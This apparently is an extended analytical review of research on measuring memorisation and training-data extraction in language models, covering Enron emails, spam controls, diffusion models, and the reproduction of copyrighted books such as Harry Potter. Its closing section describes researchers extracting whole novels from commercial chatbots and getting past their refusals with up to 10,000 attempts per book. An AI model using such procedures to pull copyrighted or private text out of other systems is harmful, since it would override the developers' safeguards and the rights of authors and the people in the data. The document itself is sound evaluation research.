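They propose to measure memorisation in bits, by comparing the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. A model that gives a passage the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a better prediction means a shorter code. What they call unintended memorisation is the saving over the reference model:

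unintended memorisation = log₂(p_model / p_reference), or 0 if the reference model predicts the passage at least as well.

If encoding a passage takes 120 bits with the reference model and 75 with the model under test, the model under test has memorised 45 bits of it. Morris and colleagues treat counterfactual memorisation as a special case in which the reference is another model of the same family. But in their own experiments on real text, the reference model was trained on a larger collection that includes the passages under test, so anything it has memorised of them is subtracted along with general knowledge.

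Morris and colleagues found that small GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter when trained on random sequences, where there is nothing to generalise. Once the training data exceeds that capacity, the model has to spread the capacity over more text, so they expected extraction of real text to fade as the training set grew. They tested this by training models on different amounts of FineWeb, a web collection, cut into 64-token sequences. With very little training text, the models completed every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. With more, the rate fell and levelled off just above zero, at nearly the same rate as for 10,000 test sequences the models had not trained on. Morris and colleagues conclude that, once the deduplicated training set is large enough, "all successful training data extraction is attributable to generalization".

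The comparison is matched, with the same source, length and procedure for both sets. The rates agree well with Hubble's results for passages planted once, but they apply to a training set from which the researchers had carefully removed repeats. Real training data contains many repeated passages, and models reproduce those most.

### The reply about near-duplicates

In *First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper and colleagues object that both papers left near-duplicates of training text among the sequences they treated as non-members. They count near-duplicates as members, so in their view a model that completes the Sixth Amendment after training without exact copies has still completed a member, probably because it memorised the amendment from near-duplicates. They add that the papers' conclusion would be too strong anyway, because any claim of extraction depends on a particular procedure and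 baseline. One procedure's failure to tell seen from unseen text does not show that others would fail too.

The objection explains the 40% convincingly, and the drop to 8% is the best evidence for it. Liu and colleagues had already said much the same. Their introduction describes many of the surviving passages as "de facto members of the training set" under a different definition, and they report no cases of what they call creative generalisation. They were criticising the common practice of deciding membership by looking for shared runs of tokens, which they show can fail whatever length one chooses. They recommend definitions that include similar text, as the one in *First Principles* does. Cooper and colleagues present Liu and colleagues' paper as an attack on extraction as evidence, but most of its argument is narrower than that.

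A tolerance for small edits does not cover everything Liu and colleagues found. Their search for similar text accepted anything within 20 edits of a 50-token passage, whereas Cooper and colleagues allow five when they measure near-verbatim extraction from books. The misquoted Sixth Amendment may well fall within five edits, but two template pages with different titles often will not, and a text with every other token replaced certainly won't. Under a strict reading of the definition, the Lyles article in the fine-tuning experiment would be a non-member, even though the model had plainly learned it from the damaged copies. Raising the tolerance enough to catch such cases would also count many passages that merely look alike as members. A model can produce the times table and the list of presidents without having trained on a near-duplicate of either text.

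The objection is harder to assess for Morris and colleagues. They say that FineWeb follows good deduplication practice and that they added a further step because 1–2% of the sequences became duplicates when cut to 64 tokens. They call the result "perfect deduplication". The step they describe targets sequences that have become identical, so it might not catch a template page or a quotation with a missing comma. If such text remained in both the training and the test sequences, the models could have completed both from memory. The completion rates for the two sets would then match, and subtracting one from the other would hide the memorisation.

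*First Principles* does not test that possibility. Someone would have to remove the near-duplicates from the test sequences and see whether the models' success rate on the rest fell. Until then, the matching rates support a narrower conclusion than the one Morris and colleagues draw. On average, having a particular sequence in a large, deduplicated training set made no visible difference to whether the model could complete it. The rates do not show where the ability to complete it came from.

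Their own results support the point about procedures. In some of their smaller experiments, the extraction rate was zero, yet a simple test based on how well the model predicted each sequence separated training text from test text with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. The models had therefore stored information about the training sequences that greedy decoding did not bring out. On the largest training sets, though, the prediction test failed too, doing no better than guessing.

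Neither 2025 paper gives much reason to doubt that a long, unusual passage reproduced word for word came from the training data. Liu and colleagues say that such completions overlap heavily with membership. But their experiment makes it hard to tell which document the passage came from, and deleting one file may not be enough to remove a text from a model.

### Doing without the retraining

As Cooper and colleagues point out, retraining requires the models being compared to be alike, whereas matched text requires similar texts under a single model. This is a weakness of retraining because two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the removed document, including hardware behaviour. Averaging over many runs helps but multiplies the computation needed. Each training run of Liu's 1.6-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of eight days on one high-end GPU. That is little computation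 by current standards, and only a large company could retrain a commercial model even once.

One way to reduce the training needed is to put several experiments into the same run. *Train Once, Answer All* did this when it repeated Liu's exact-deletion experiment, removing 1,000 passages that an earlier checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B could complete, many of them software licences and other boilerplate. Another way is to use an existing model that happened to be trained on different data, as some studies of books do. A third is to train a predictor that estimates the effect of removing a document, but Zhang and colleagues note that this took about 300,000 models for a standard collection of small images.

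Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose to avoid the second model altogether. They ask whether the model would have been likely to produce the suffix after some other prefix. If it often writes "John Doe" whatever comes before, then writing it after "The murder was committed by" is poor evidence that it remembers that sentence. They call a suffix s with prefix p memorised if it passes two tests:

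P(s | p) > m  and  P(s | p) / P(s) > n.

The first test requires the model to produce the suffix with a reasonable probability. Tiwari and colleagues set m at 1% for four-token suffixes and 0.01% for 50-token ones. The second requires the suffix to be much more likely after its own prefix than in general. To estimate P(s), they draw thousands of random prefixes q₁, …, q_c from the training data and average:

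P(s) ≈ (1/c) × [P(s | q₁) + … + P(s | q_c)].

Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 2% after the murder sentence and 0.5% after an average prefix, a ratio of 4. If the model gives a rare name the same 2% after the name's own prefix but one in a million after an average prefix, the ratio is 20,000. The cut-off n lies between such ratios. For each model, Tiwari and colleagues set n to the average ratio among suffixes they know to be easy to predict.

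To see whether the ratio tracks counterfactual memorisation, Tiwari and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They picked 50 passages ending in names that ranged from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. For each passage, they trained a model on the data with that passage removed. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is encouraging for a method that needs no retraining but leaves about half of the variation unexplained. They recommend using the ratio to rank passages, but not to replace the counterfactual score.

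They then applied both tests to OPT and Llama, two families of open models. On the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that passed the first test, the usual standard for memorisation, failed the second. The share was highest for four-token names, many of them politicians, celebrities and countries. About 40% failed in a sample of 1,000 passages from a 2023 extraction contest, each of which occurs exactly once in the Pile. The Pile could still contain altered copies of these passages, so this result is also consistent with Liu's.

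Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a model could produce the failing passages without having trained on them. They did not retrain OPT or Llama to check this, and the WikiText experiment covers only 50 short endings in a far smaller model. The percentages also depend on n, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing n does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate. Running the two tests on matched passages that the models had never seen would have shown how often the tests classify such text as memorised.

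Such a set would probably have exposed a gap in the formula. The ratio corrects for suffixes that are likely after any prefix, but not for those that are predictable only from their own prefix. Any decent model will write the second half of the ten times table after the first half, but almost never after a random prefix, so the ratio is very large and the table looks memorised. The same happens with a slide title that the model copies from the prompt. A high cut-off might exclude some of these cases, but it would also miss passages that the model has memorised.

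## Enron emails and unseen spam: checking that repeated sampling does not find text by luck

Researchers can test a model on text it has never seen without retraining it, as Hayes and colleagues did with emails in 2024. They wanted to count a passage as extracted if a persistent user would eventually get it, and some of their settings allowed hundreds of thousands of attempts. With that many attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck.

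Someone picking 50 tokens at random, each from only 40 options, would need about 10⁸⁰ attempts to produce a given passage. The greater concern is that a language model writes fluent English, so it has a much better chance of producing an ordinary sentence it never saw. In *First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues argue that the number of attempts means little until one compares it with the number needed for similar unseen text.

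### Counting attempts

Hayes and colleagues call a training passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent samples from its prefix would include the exact suffix at least once with probability p or more. Let q be the generation probability. A single sample misses the suffix with probability 1 − q, and all n samples miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the condition is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

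For a suffix with a generation probability of 1 in 100,000 and p = 0.9, the formula gives log(0.1) / log(0.99999), or about 230,000 samples. For p = 0.1, it gives about 10,500. Very improbable suffixes can therefore count as extracted when n is large and p is small.

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 samples from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed with it.

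The tester chooses n and p. A thief looking for credit card numbers can check each guess elsewhere, so even a small chance of success over many attempts is a problem. For generic phrases, a developer might tolerate a much higher chance.

Each choice of n and p sets a minimum value of q. With 500,000 samples, that minimum is about 1 in 217,000 for p = 0.9 and about 1 in 4.7 million for p = 0.1. Even 1 in 4.7 million requires a typical probability of about 74% per token over 50 tokens. Text that qualifies by luck must therefore be fairly predictable, and the control has to measure how common such text is among emails outside the training data.

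### The two sets of emails

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails, which are in the Pile and so in Pythia's training data. They used the standard 50-token prefixes and suffixes, and top-k sampling with k = 40.

With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% of the emails. Repeated sampling exceeded that rate after about 17 samples for p = 0.5 and about 169 for p = 0.999. With no limit on the number of samples, the rate reached 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the greedy rate was 3.07% and the maximum was 16.07%.

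The maximum for Pythia 2.8B is so low because roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes had a probability of exactly zero. In each of them, at least one correct token was not among the model's 40 most likely tokens, so top-k sampling could never produce the suffix, regardless of the number of attempts. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary could in principle produce any text, but most long passages would take far too many attempts to be practical.

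Hayes and colleagues then ran the same test on 10,000 emails from TREC 2007, a public collection for testing spam filters. With p = 0.9 and n = 500,000 samples, 4.4% of the Enron emails (about 440) met the criterion, compared with 0.3% of the TREC emails (about 30). With p = 0.1 and very large n, the rates were over 5% for Enron and under 1% for TREC.

They also describe the TREC rate for p = 0.1 as "effectively 0%" until n exceeds 50,000, but this must include rates of about 0.3%. At 50,000 samples, p = 0.1 counts any suffix with a probability of at least 1 in 475,000. About 30 TREC emails had already met the stricter minimum of 1 in 217,000, so those emails count too.

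The paper's conclusion that matches with training text are "almost surely due to memorization" is a little strong for the most permissive settings. If the TREC emails are a fair control, about 7% of the Enron matches for p = 0.9 and 500,000 samples could have occurred without memorisation, and perhaps as many as a fifth for p = 0.1. The conclusion is much safer for suffixes that need only a few dozen samples, because hardly any unseen emails need anywhere near so few. The least certain cases are the suffixes that do not qualify for p = 0.9 even with 500,000 samples, which make up about half of the 9.04% maximum.

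The control covers only Pythia 2.8B. Larger models reproduce more training text, but they are also better at predicting text outside their training data, so the 16.07% for Pythia 12B needs its own control.

### How well spam matches corporate email

Both sets consist of emails, with passages of the same length, but their sources are quite different. TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a series of contests organised by NIST, the US standards agency. The filters in this contest had to sort a stream of messages into spam and legitimate mail (NIST, *Proceedings*, 2007), so the collection contains both. Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, count 50,199 spam messages and 25,220 legitimate ones, which were all the mail one server received between April and July 2007. Hayes and colleagues do not say whether they used both kinds. A random draw of 10,000 from the whole collection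 would include about 3,300 legitimate emails.

The 2007 edition was a good choice. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) reports that the legitimate mail in the 2005 edition came largely from Enron, so using it would have put training text into the control. Much of the legitimate mail in the 2007 edition came from the University of Waterloo in Canada.

Spam is an imperfect control for office email, though. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* calls its language "a distinctive genre", often on topics that rarely come up in legitimate mail. Pythia had also trained on a lot of Enron's mail. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists 0.88 gigabytes of it, which appears twice in each full pass through the collection. A model that has learned the company's names, jargon and habits can probably predict an unseen Enron email better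 than it can predict spam. Part of the gap between 4.4% and 0.3% may therefore reflect familiarity with Enron in general, which would make memorisation of particular emails look more common than it is.

The source of a text affects the results. When Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia on other parts of its training data, they found lower rates for Wikipedia than for Enron and higher rates for GitHub code. Pythia had trained on all three, so membership in the training data cannot explain the differences. Some may be due to how often each source repeats itself, and some to how predictable it is.

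The Enron emails contain a lot of repeated text. *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models* (2022) reports that many messages include chains of earlier emails, along with lists of addresses and other header information. It removed these chains because they spoiled the text its models generated, and *ParaGuide* (2023) also describes removing duplicates and threads before training. An email quoted in three replies appears four times in the training data, so a model is more likely to memorise it. The test is right to count this as memorisation, but a model can also partly predict a list of colleagues' addresses it never saw, because they all end in the same company name.

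A difference in formatting could matter even more. Gao and colleagues kept only the body of each Enron email. A raw email begins with dates, server names, long identification codes and other routing information, which can easily fill the first 100 tokens. Hayes and colleagues do not say whether they removed this from the TREC emails. If they left it in, much of the control consisted of codes that no model could guess, and we could learn little about unseen prose from a rate near zero.

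Contamination would have the opposite effect. Spammers send the same template to many people with small changes, and some of these templates are on the web. *Learning to Identify Regular Expressions that Describe Email Campaigns* (2012) describes a way to recognise such templates automatically, using 63,512 spam emails in 100 batches from a public archive. The Pile includes 227 gigabytes of general web pages, some of which could easily quote spam, perhaps in warnings about scams. The TREC usage agreement forbids users to republish the collection, which makes a direct copy in the Pile less likely, but the same template could have reached the web by another route. Hayes and colleagues do not report searching for overlaps.

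If Pythia had memorised some of the templates, the TREC rate would be too high and the comparison would understate memorisation. This effect must be small, because contamination can account for at most the 30 or so TREC emails that qualified. The mismatch in source and format could have a larger effect. To explain the whole gap, unseen Enron emails would have to qualify about 15 times as often as TREC emails, which seems unlikely for ordinary messages but quite possible for address lists, and more so if the TREC emails still had their headers. Templates also make the 0.3% less precise than a sample of 10,000 suggests, because all 30 successes could come from a few mass mailings.

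Held-out data from the Pile would have been a closer control. Gao and colleagues set aside two random samples, each 0.1% of the Pile, for testing models. Based on the average length of an Enron email, these samples should contain about 1,000 of them, with the same source and format as the candidates. The small number is a drawback because a rate of 0.3% would mean only three emails. Gao and colleagues removed verbatim copies of the held-out documents from the training data, but Pythia would still have trained on replies that quote some of these emails. This contamination would at least make the result more conservative.

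*First Principles*, which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, counts this comparison among the "informal sanity checks" in earlier work because the comparison does not use the unseen emails to set a threshold for calling a passage memorised. The comparison works well as a check against pure luck, but it is weaker evidence of how many of the Enron matches are memorised passages and how many are predictable office email.

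### The same emails and diffusion models

In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same two datasets with a different kind of model. A diffusion language model starts with a text in which some or all tokens are hidden and fills them in over several steps, often several tokens at a time and in no fixed order, rather than from left to right.

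Luo and colleagues adapted the definition so that a passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable, for a given set of hidden positions, if the probability that at least one of n attempts restores every hidden token is p or more. The order in which tokens are filled in varies, so a single run no longer gives the generation probability, and they average over many runs.

Luo and colleagues trained diffusion models with 170 million, 629 million and 1.1 billion parameters on a large general collection of text, then fine-tuned them for one pass over the Enron emails. For the control, they took 10,000 passages of 100 tokens each from Enron and the same number from TREC 2007. They hid a quarter of the tokens in each passage and used 512 sampling queries per passage to estimate how likely the model was to restore them. The distribution of estimates for Enron was shifted towards higher probabilities than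 the one for TREC 2007, which they take as a sign that their measure captures memorisation and not generalisation.

The shift shows that the models restored Enron passages more easily than TREC passages, but it doesn't show why. Fine-tuning on Enron emails teaches a model their style as well as particular messages, and learning the style would also shift the distribution for Enron emails outside the training data. The mismatch therefore matters more here than it did for Pythia, because the models' last training before the test used only Enron emails.

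The task also makes guessing easier, because the model sees 75 of the 100 tokens, including text on both sides of most gaps. One example of memorisation that Luo and colleagues print, from the models' earlier training data, is a passage on climate change whose hidden tokens include the "house" in "greenhouse gases". A model can fill many of the gaps in a passage without having memorised it, although restoring all of them at once is still hard.

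A shift in the whole distribution is also weak evidence about extraction, which depends on the few passages with very high probabilities. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues asked the models to complete 3,000 email addresses from Enron messages, with 10,000 attempts at each. For p = 0.5, the three diffusion models produced 2, 10 and 16 addresses, from smallest to largest, and no phone numbers in a similar test. An ordinary left-to-right model with 1.1 billion parameters and the same training produced 213 addresses and 5 phone numbers.

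The two smaller diffusion models showed the same kind of shift between Enron and TREC as the largest. Luo and colleagues argue that these models had therefore learned from the Enron data, and that poor training alone does not explain their low extraction counts. This is reasonable, but learning Enron's style would be enough to produce the shift. Since Luo and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves, they could have kept 10,000 Enron emails, and any replies that quoted them, out of the training data and used those emails as the control.

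## Books: changing the model and changing the book

With books, researchers can compare different texts on the same model, as in the Enron comparison, or test the same text on a different model. The second control is possible because at least one developer left whole copyrighted books out of its training data. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues used both controls when they measured how much of particular books open models had memorised. They looked at individual books because courts hearing lawsuits over training data have to decide whether someone copied a particular work, and an average over a large collection can hide one book that a model has stored almost completely.

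### Measuring a whole book

The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used as training data. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 of these books. They drew half at random and picked the rest, which included works by authors who were suing Meta, popular novels and some obscure titles.

For each book, they took the first 100 tokens and calculated the probability that the model would generate the second half given the first, with the usual top-k sampling. They then moved forward ten characters and repeated the calculation, continuing to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 passages. They overlapped the passages because outsiders don't know where a developer's software cut a book into training sequences, and a model that fails to complete a passage from one starting point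 may succeed from another a few words later.

The main result for each book is its coverage, which is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix that meets the 0.1% threshold for extraction. Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's models, had a coverage of about 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Coverage falls when the minimum probability rises:

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
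|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels, so training on a book is not enough to make a model memorise it. Even Llama 3.1 70B had coverage below 2% for most of the 200 books, and only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages met the 0.1% threshold.

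High coverage does not show that the whole book can be extracted, because each test supplies 50 tokens of the real text. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. With a little help at the chapter breaks, the model produced nearly the entire 304-page novel. The output's word-level similarity to the Books3 copy was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. When they ran the same program on *Sandman Slim*, the model named some of the characters correctly, but it fell into a loop and reproduced no text that the researchers could identify.

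One of the few differences between the model's *Harry Potter* text and the Books3 version shows that the model had learned from more than one copy. In Books3, Hagrid says "I'd best get this bike away", but the model's output has "takin' Sirius his bike back". That wording comes from editions printed before 2004.

### The same books, a different model

If a page of *Harry Potter* were easy to predict, a model that had never seen it should predict it too. To test this, Cooper and colleagues used Phi 4, which Microsoft trained on synthetic text, licensed websites and public-domain books, but not on whole copyrighted books. They ran it on the 200 books with the standard procedure and on four copyrighted ones with prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens.

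Phi 4 did reproduce some passages. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it completed the copyright notice and text in four small areas. Three contained quotations, from a 1962 speech by Malcolm X, the King James Bible and Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. The fourth was a list of page numbers left over from converting the e-book to plain text. In Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her*, it completed only the copyright notice. The passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* all appear on sites such as Goodreads, where readers post quotations. The researchers found every passage extracted from *Harry Potter* on three different web pages and then stopped looking.

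They conclude that Phi 4 had memorised these passages from other sources, so the successes are genuine extractions. They give two reasons, which they describe as suggestive but not definitive: every passage is easy to find on the web, and almost all of them were also extractable from the other models. Both would also be true of a passage that was merely easy to guess. Other models would guess it too, and fans have posted so much of *Harry Potter* online that a web search would probably find it. Phi 4 is very unlikely to have guessed Obama's line about "a skinny kid with a funny name", but finding an ordinary sentence from a very famous novel online is weaker evidence that the model memorised it.

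Carlini and colleagues used a similar method in 2022, when they compared GPT-Neo with GPT-2. The gap between GPT-Neo's 40% and GPT-2's 6% came from a sample rich in repeated text, and it was narrower when they drew 100,000 passages from the Pile at random. Given 950 tokens of context, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of the suffixes in the random sample and the largest GPT-2 completed 2%. GPT-2 could therefore match a larger share of GPT-Neo's successes on ordinary text, so the control matters more there.

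The same comparison suggests that better prediction alone doesn't explain why larger models completed more of the Pile. The completion rate of the GPT-Neo models rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, while that of the GPT-2 models hardly grew.

Changing the model avoids the main difficulty of the Enron control, because the candidate and control passages are the same and need no matching. However, the models may differ in much more than whether they trained on the text. Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models whose training data overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether more careful data preparation or slight differences in the data's content caused this. Similarly, Pythia 12B trained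 on *Harry Potter* but could reproduce almost none of it.

A second model can therefore fail on a book for reasons unrelated to whether it trained on the book. It may also be worse at predicting prose in general. Phi 4 is about a fifth of the size of Llama 3.1 70B, and a larger model might predict passages that Phi 4 cannot, even without having trained on them. Cooper and colleagues included Llama 2 13B, which is similar in size to Phi 4 and had trained on Books3, but their most striking results come from the 70-billion-parameter models. To find out how well those models predict text they have not trained on, the researchers had to test them on books outside their training data.

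### The same model, new books

The researchers bought four books published in 2025: Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir *Careless People* (March), and the novels *Great Big Beautiful Life* by Emily Henry (April), *The Emperor of Gladness* by Ocean Vuong (May) and *The Society of Unknowable Objects* by Gareth Brown (July). They ran all four through the 14 models with the same sliding window.

Papers disagree about when the training data for Llama 3.1 ends. Cooper and colleagues give July 2024, while others give December 2023. December 2023 is the better date, because Meta gives it as the cutoff for the pretraining data and released the model in July 2024. The difference doesn't matter here, because the first of the four books came out in March 2025, almost eight months after the release. The newest of the 14 models, Qwen 2.5, dates from September 2024, so it also predates the books.

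They also varied the prefix length from 25 to 800 tokens for *Great Big Beautiful Life* on five models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Phi 4. Coverage was 0% at every length, apart from the copyright notice. In Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, lengthening the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised coverage of *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

This result answers an objection that the economist Tyler Cowen made as a joke after the *New York Times* sued OpenAI. Cowen wrote that anyone who measures a toothpick in just the right way and converts the measurement into English can find that day's lead article in it, so the *Times* should sue the toothpick company. The joke implies that a sufficiently specific prompt can get any text out of a model, and that the prompter has then supplied the text. If that were true of ordinary prefixes, prompting a model with 800 tokens of a new novel should at least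 occasionally produce the next 50, but it did not.

Among about 62,000 passages from *Great Big Beautiful Life*, excluding the copyright notice, the most probable suffix for Llama 3.1 70B had a generation probability on the order of 1 in 10 quadrillion. This is 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

That gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a generation probability is the product of 50 token probabilities. The most probable suffix averaged roughly 50% per token, and reaching the threshold requires an average of about 87%. Most novels have no stretches that predictable, but more formulaic text might. The 62,000 passages also overlap heavily and amount to only about 3,000 separate suffixes. Cooper and colleagues think they could safely have used a threshold below 0.1%, but would need a much larger set of controls to justify it.

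The other three new books gave the same result once the researchers had set aside borrowed text. *Careless People* takes its title from a sentence in *The Great Gatsby* and quotes it at the front, and Llama 3.1 70B completed the quotation with a probability of 2.8%. The memoir also quotes Facebook posts by Mark Zuckerberg, and Llama 1 65B assigned a probability of 13.5% to the rest of a 2016 post about a rocket explosion that had destroyed a satellite. In *The Emperor of Gladness*, the matches included a verse from the Gospel of Mark. Such quotations contaminate the controls, and the researchers had to read every match to find them. With the standard prefix, no suffix from text original to the four books had a probability as high as 1 in 10 billion.

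A model can complete the copyright notice of a book that did not exist when it was trained, so completing the notice of an older book is no evidence that it trained on that book. A 2,000-character notice makes up 0.4% of a 500,000-character novel, so we can learn little from coverage as low as that of *Sandman Slim* without checking which passages the model completed.

### What the two controls rule out together

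Each control covers a weakness of the other:

| | Copyrighted books in Books3 | Books from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (trained on Books3) | From almost nothing to about 96%, depending on the book | Only notices and quotations |
| Phi 4 (not trained on whole copyrighted books) | Only notices, quotations and page numbers | Only notices and quotations |

Coverage is high only when a model trained on Books3 is tested on a book from Books3. Llama 3.1 70B had low coverage of the new books, so a general ability to guess long stretches of English prose does not explain its high coverage of *Harry Potter*. The book is not simply easy to predict either, because Phi 4 had low coverage of it.

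*Harry Potter* might still be easy to predict, but only for a very capable model. Neither control tests this, because Phi 4 is less capable and the four new books may be harder to predict. Such predictability could explain a few isolated passages in a book with low coverage, but it can't plausibly explain 96% coverage or a model that writes out a novel from its first few words. The new books are also a poor match for Books3 in some respects. They are three novels and a memoir, all recent, while Books3 also contains cookery books, plays and academic studies. Later work by some of the same researchers deals with this more directly by pairing books by the same author and setting a threshold for each book.

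Four ordinary trade books contain little repetitive text, so such text also needs separate attention. A memoir by the comedian Sarah Silverman repeats the sentence "I will not wet the bed" four times in a row. The probability of this passage was higher than usual but stayed below 0.1%. Some repetitive text, such as lists of page numbers, did cross the threshold, and Cooper and colleagues excluded it from their claims about creative writing. Together with the copyright notices and author biographies, it came to a few hundred cases among millions of passages.

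Using these controls, they also tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models, whose developers have not said whether they used Books3. When one of these models completes a distinctive passage with a probability above 0.1%, they infer that the passage was in its training data. They do not infer that the whole book was in the training data, or that the passage came from Books3.

### Allowing small differences

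The 2025 procedure requires an exact match, so it misses a suffix in which the model changes one comma. In March 2026, Cooper and colleagues extended it to near-verbatim matches by adding the probabilities of all suffixes within five token edits of the true one.

Accepting near-matches creates a new way to get false positives. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 50-token suffix, more than a trillion sequences differ from the true one by at most two substitutions. Most are nonsense with negligible probability, but the total probability of the accepted sequences can only go up as the tolerance grows, for unseen text as well as for training text.

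They therefore ran the same procedure on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after OLMo 2's training cutoff. The extraction rate stayed close to zero for all three model sizes and at every tolerance from zero to five edits. For the largest model, the rate on 10,000 passages from the training data rose to 2.57%. The control closely matches the training passages in source and format, but it tests the tolerance on encyclopedia articles and not on fiction. On *The Great Gatsby*, allowing five edits added 1,606 passages to those extracted from Llama 2 70B, and the exact suffix had a probability of zero for about 80% of the added passages. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash, and matches that close are hard to explain as lucky guesses.

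### Commercial chatbots and near-verbatim recall

All of these measurements need the model's token probabilities, which companies that sell access to chatbots generally don't provide. So Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, had to work from the text the systems returned. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025.

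The procedure has two phases. In the first, the researchers gave the system the beginning of a book's opening sentence or sentences and asked for an exact continuation. The system passed if the longest run of words its reply shared with the true continuation covered at least 60% of that continuation. They used this phase only to decide whether to go on, and did not count a pass as extraction. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the system to continue, without supplying any more of the real text, until it refused, announced the end of the book, or they reached a fixed limit on requests.

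A chatbot that recites a novel in this way may skip a line, change the punctuation or drift into its own version of the story and come back. An exact comparison of the two texts would be too strict, and counting every shared phrase would be far too lenient. Ahmed and colleagues therefore defined a measure called near-verbatim recall, which they calculate in five steps:

1. Find the runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and in the output.
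2. Join neighbouring runs if the gap between them is at most two words in both texts.
3. Discard anything shorter than 20 words.
4. Join what is left across gaps of up to ten words, provided that the gaps in the two texts differ in length by no more than three words.
5. Discard anything shorter than 100 words.

Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words in the remaining blocks divided by the number of words in the book. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, for example, six runs separated by small differences join into a block that spans 150 words of the novel but contributes 141, because the words in the gaps do not count.

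The minimum of 100 words is about 130 to 140 tokens, well over twice the usual 50. The measure probably gives too low a figure overall, because it misses text that the system produces in the wrong order and passages with too many small changes. It also counts each part of the book only once, however often the system repeats it.

Ahmed and colleagues tested two books in the public domain in the United States, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and eleven under copyright there. Llama 3.1 70B had largely memorised most of them, including *1984*, *The Hobbit* and two *Harry Potter* novels. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, recall was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by these figures, because they used different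 settings for each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984* and of both public-domain books. Most of the other experiments gave 10% or less, though a low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3% recall of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

### One control book

The control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, one of the four new books from the open-model study. It came out on 31 July 2025, after all four systems' cutoffs, the latest of which is January 2025. All four systems failed the first phase, so the second phase never began.

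That is the right result, but it is weak evidence about how often the procedure goes wrong. A procedure that wrongly flagged half of all new novels would still have an even chance of passing a test on one. Testing four systems does not help much, because they all had to continue the same opening, and another book might start with a more predictable sentence. The same novel provided tens of thousands of overlapping passages in the open-model study, but here each system was tested only on its opening.

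The control also stopped before the stage that produces the results, the measurement of near-verbatim recall, so it can't show how often the five steps would find a 100-word block in a novel outside the system's training data. There is some indirect evidence from GPT-4.1, which passed the first phase for *A Game of Thrones* and then wrote its own version of the opening scene, with the right characters and events. Both texts contain "A shadow emerged from the" but then continue differently. GPT-4.1's recall for the book was exactly 0%, so the measure did not count a close imitation as a copy in this case.

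A failure in the first phase is weak evidence about whether a book was in the training data. All four systems also failed this phase on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance by Courtney Milan that was one of the thirteen candidates. It is in Books3, so it was quite possibly in the training data, whereas the control could not have been. We would expect the systems to fail on the control if they can't guess unseen novels, but they also fail on books for other reasons.

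Refusals are one of those reasons. A system that refuses to continue a new novel produces no matching text, even if it could have predicted some. If the researchers recorded that as a failure, it would look like a clean negative result and could hide a false positive. Two of the four systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, did not refuse in the first phase for any book, so they must have attempted the new novel and got it wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did tend to refuse, and the researchers had to get around this, with a limit of 10,000 attempts per book. Their failures could be wrong continuations or unbroken series of refusals, since both fall below the pass mark. Recording refusals separately would distinguish the two.

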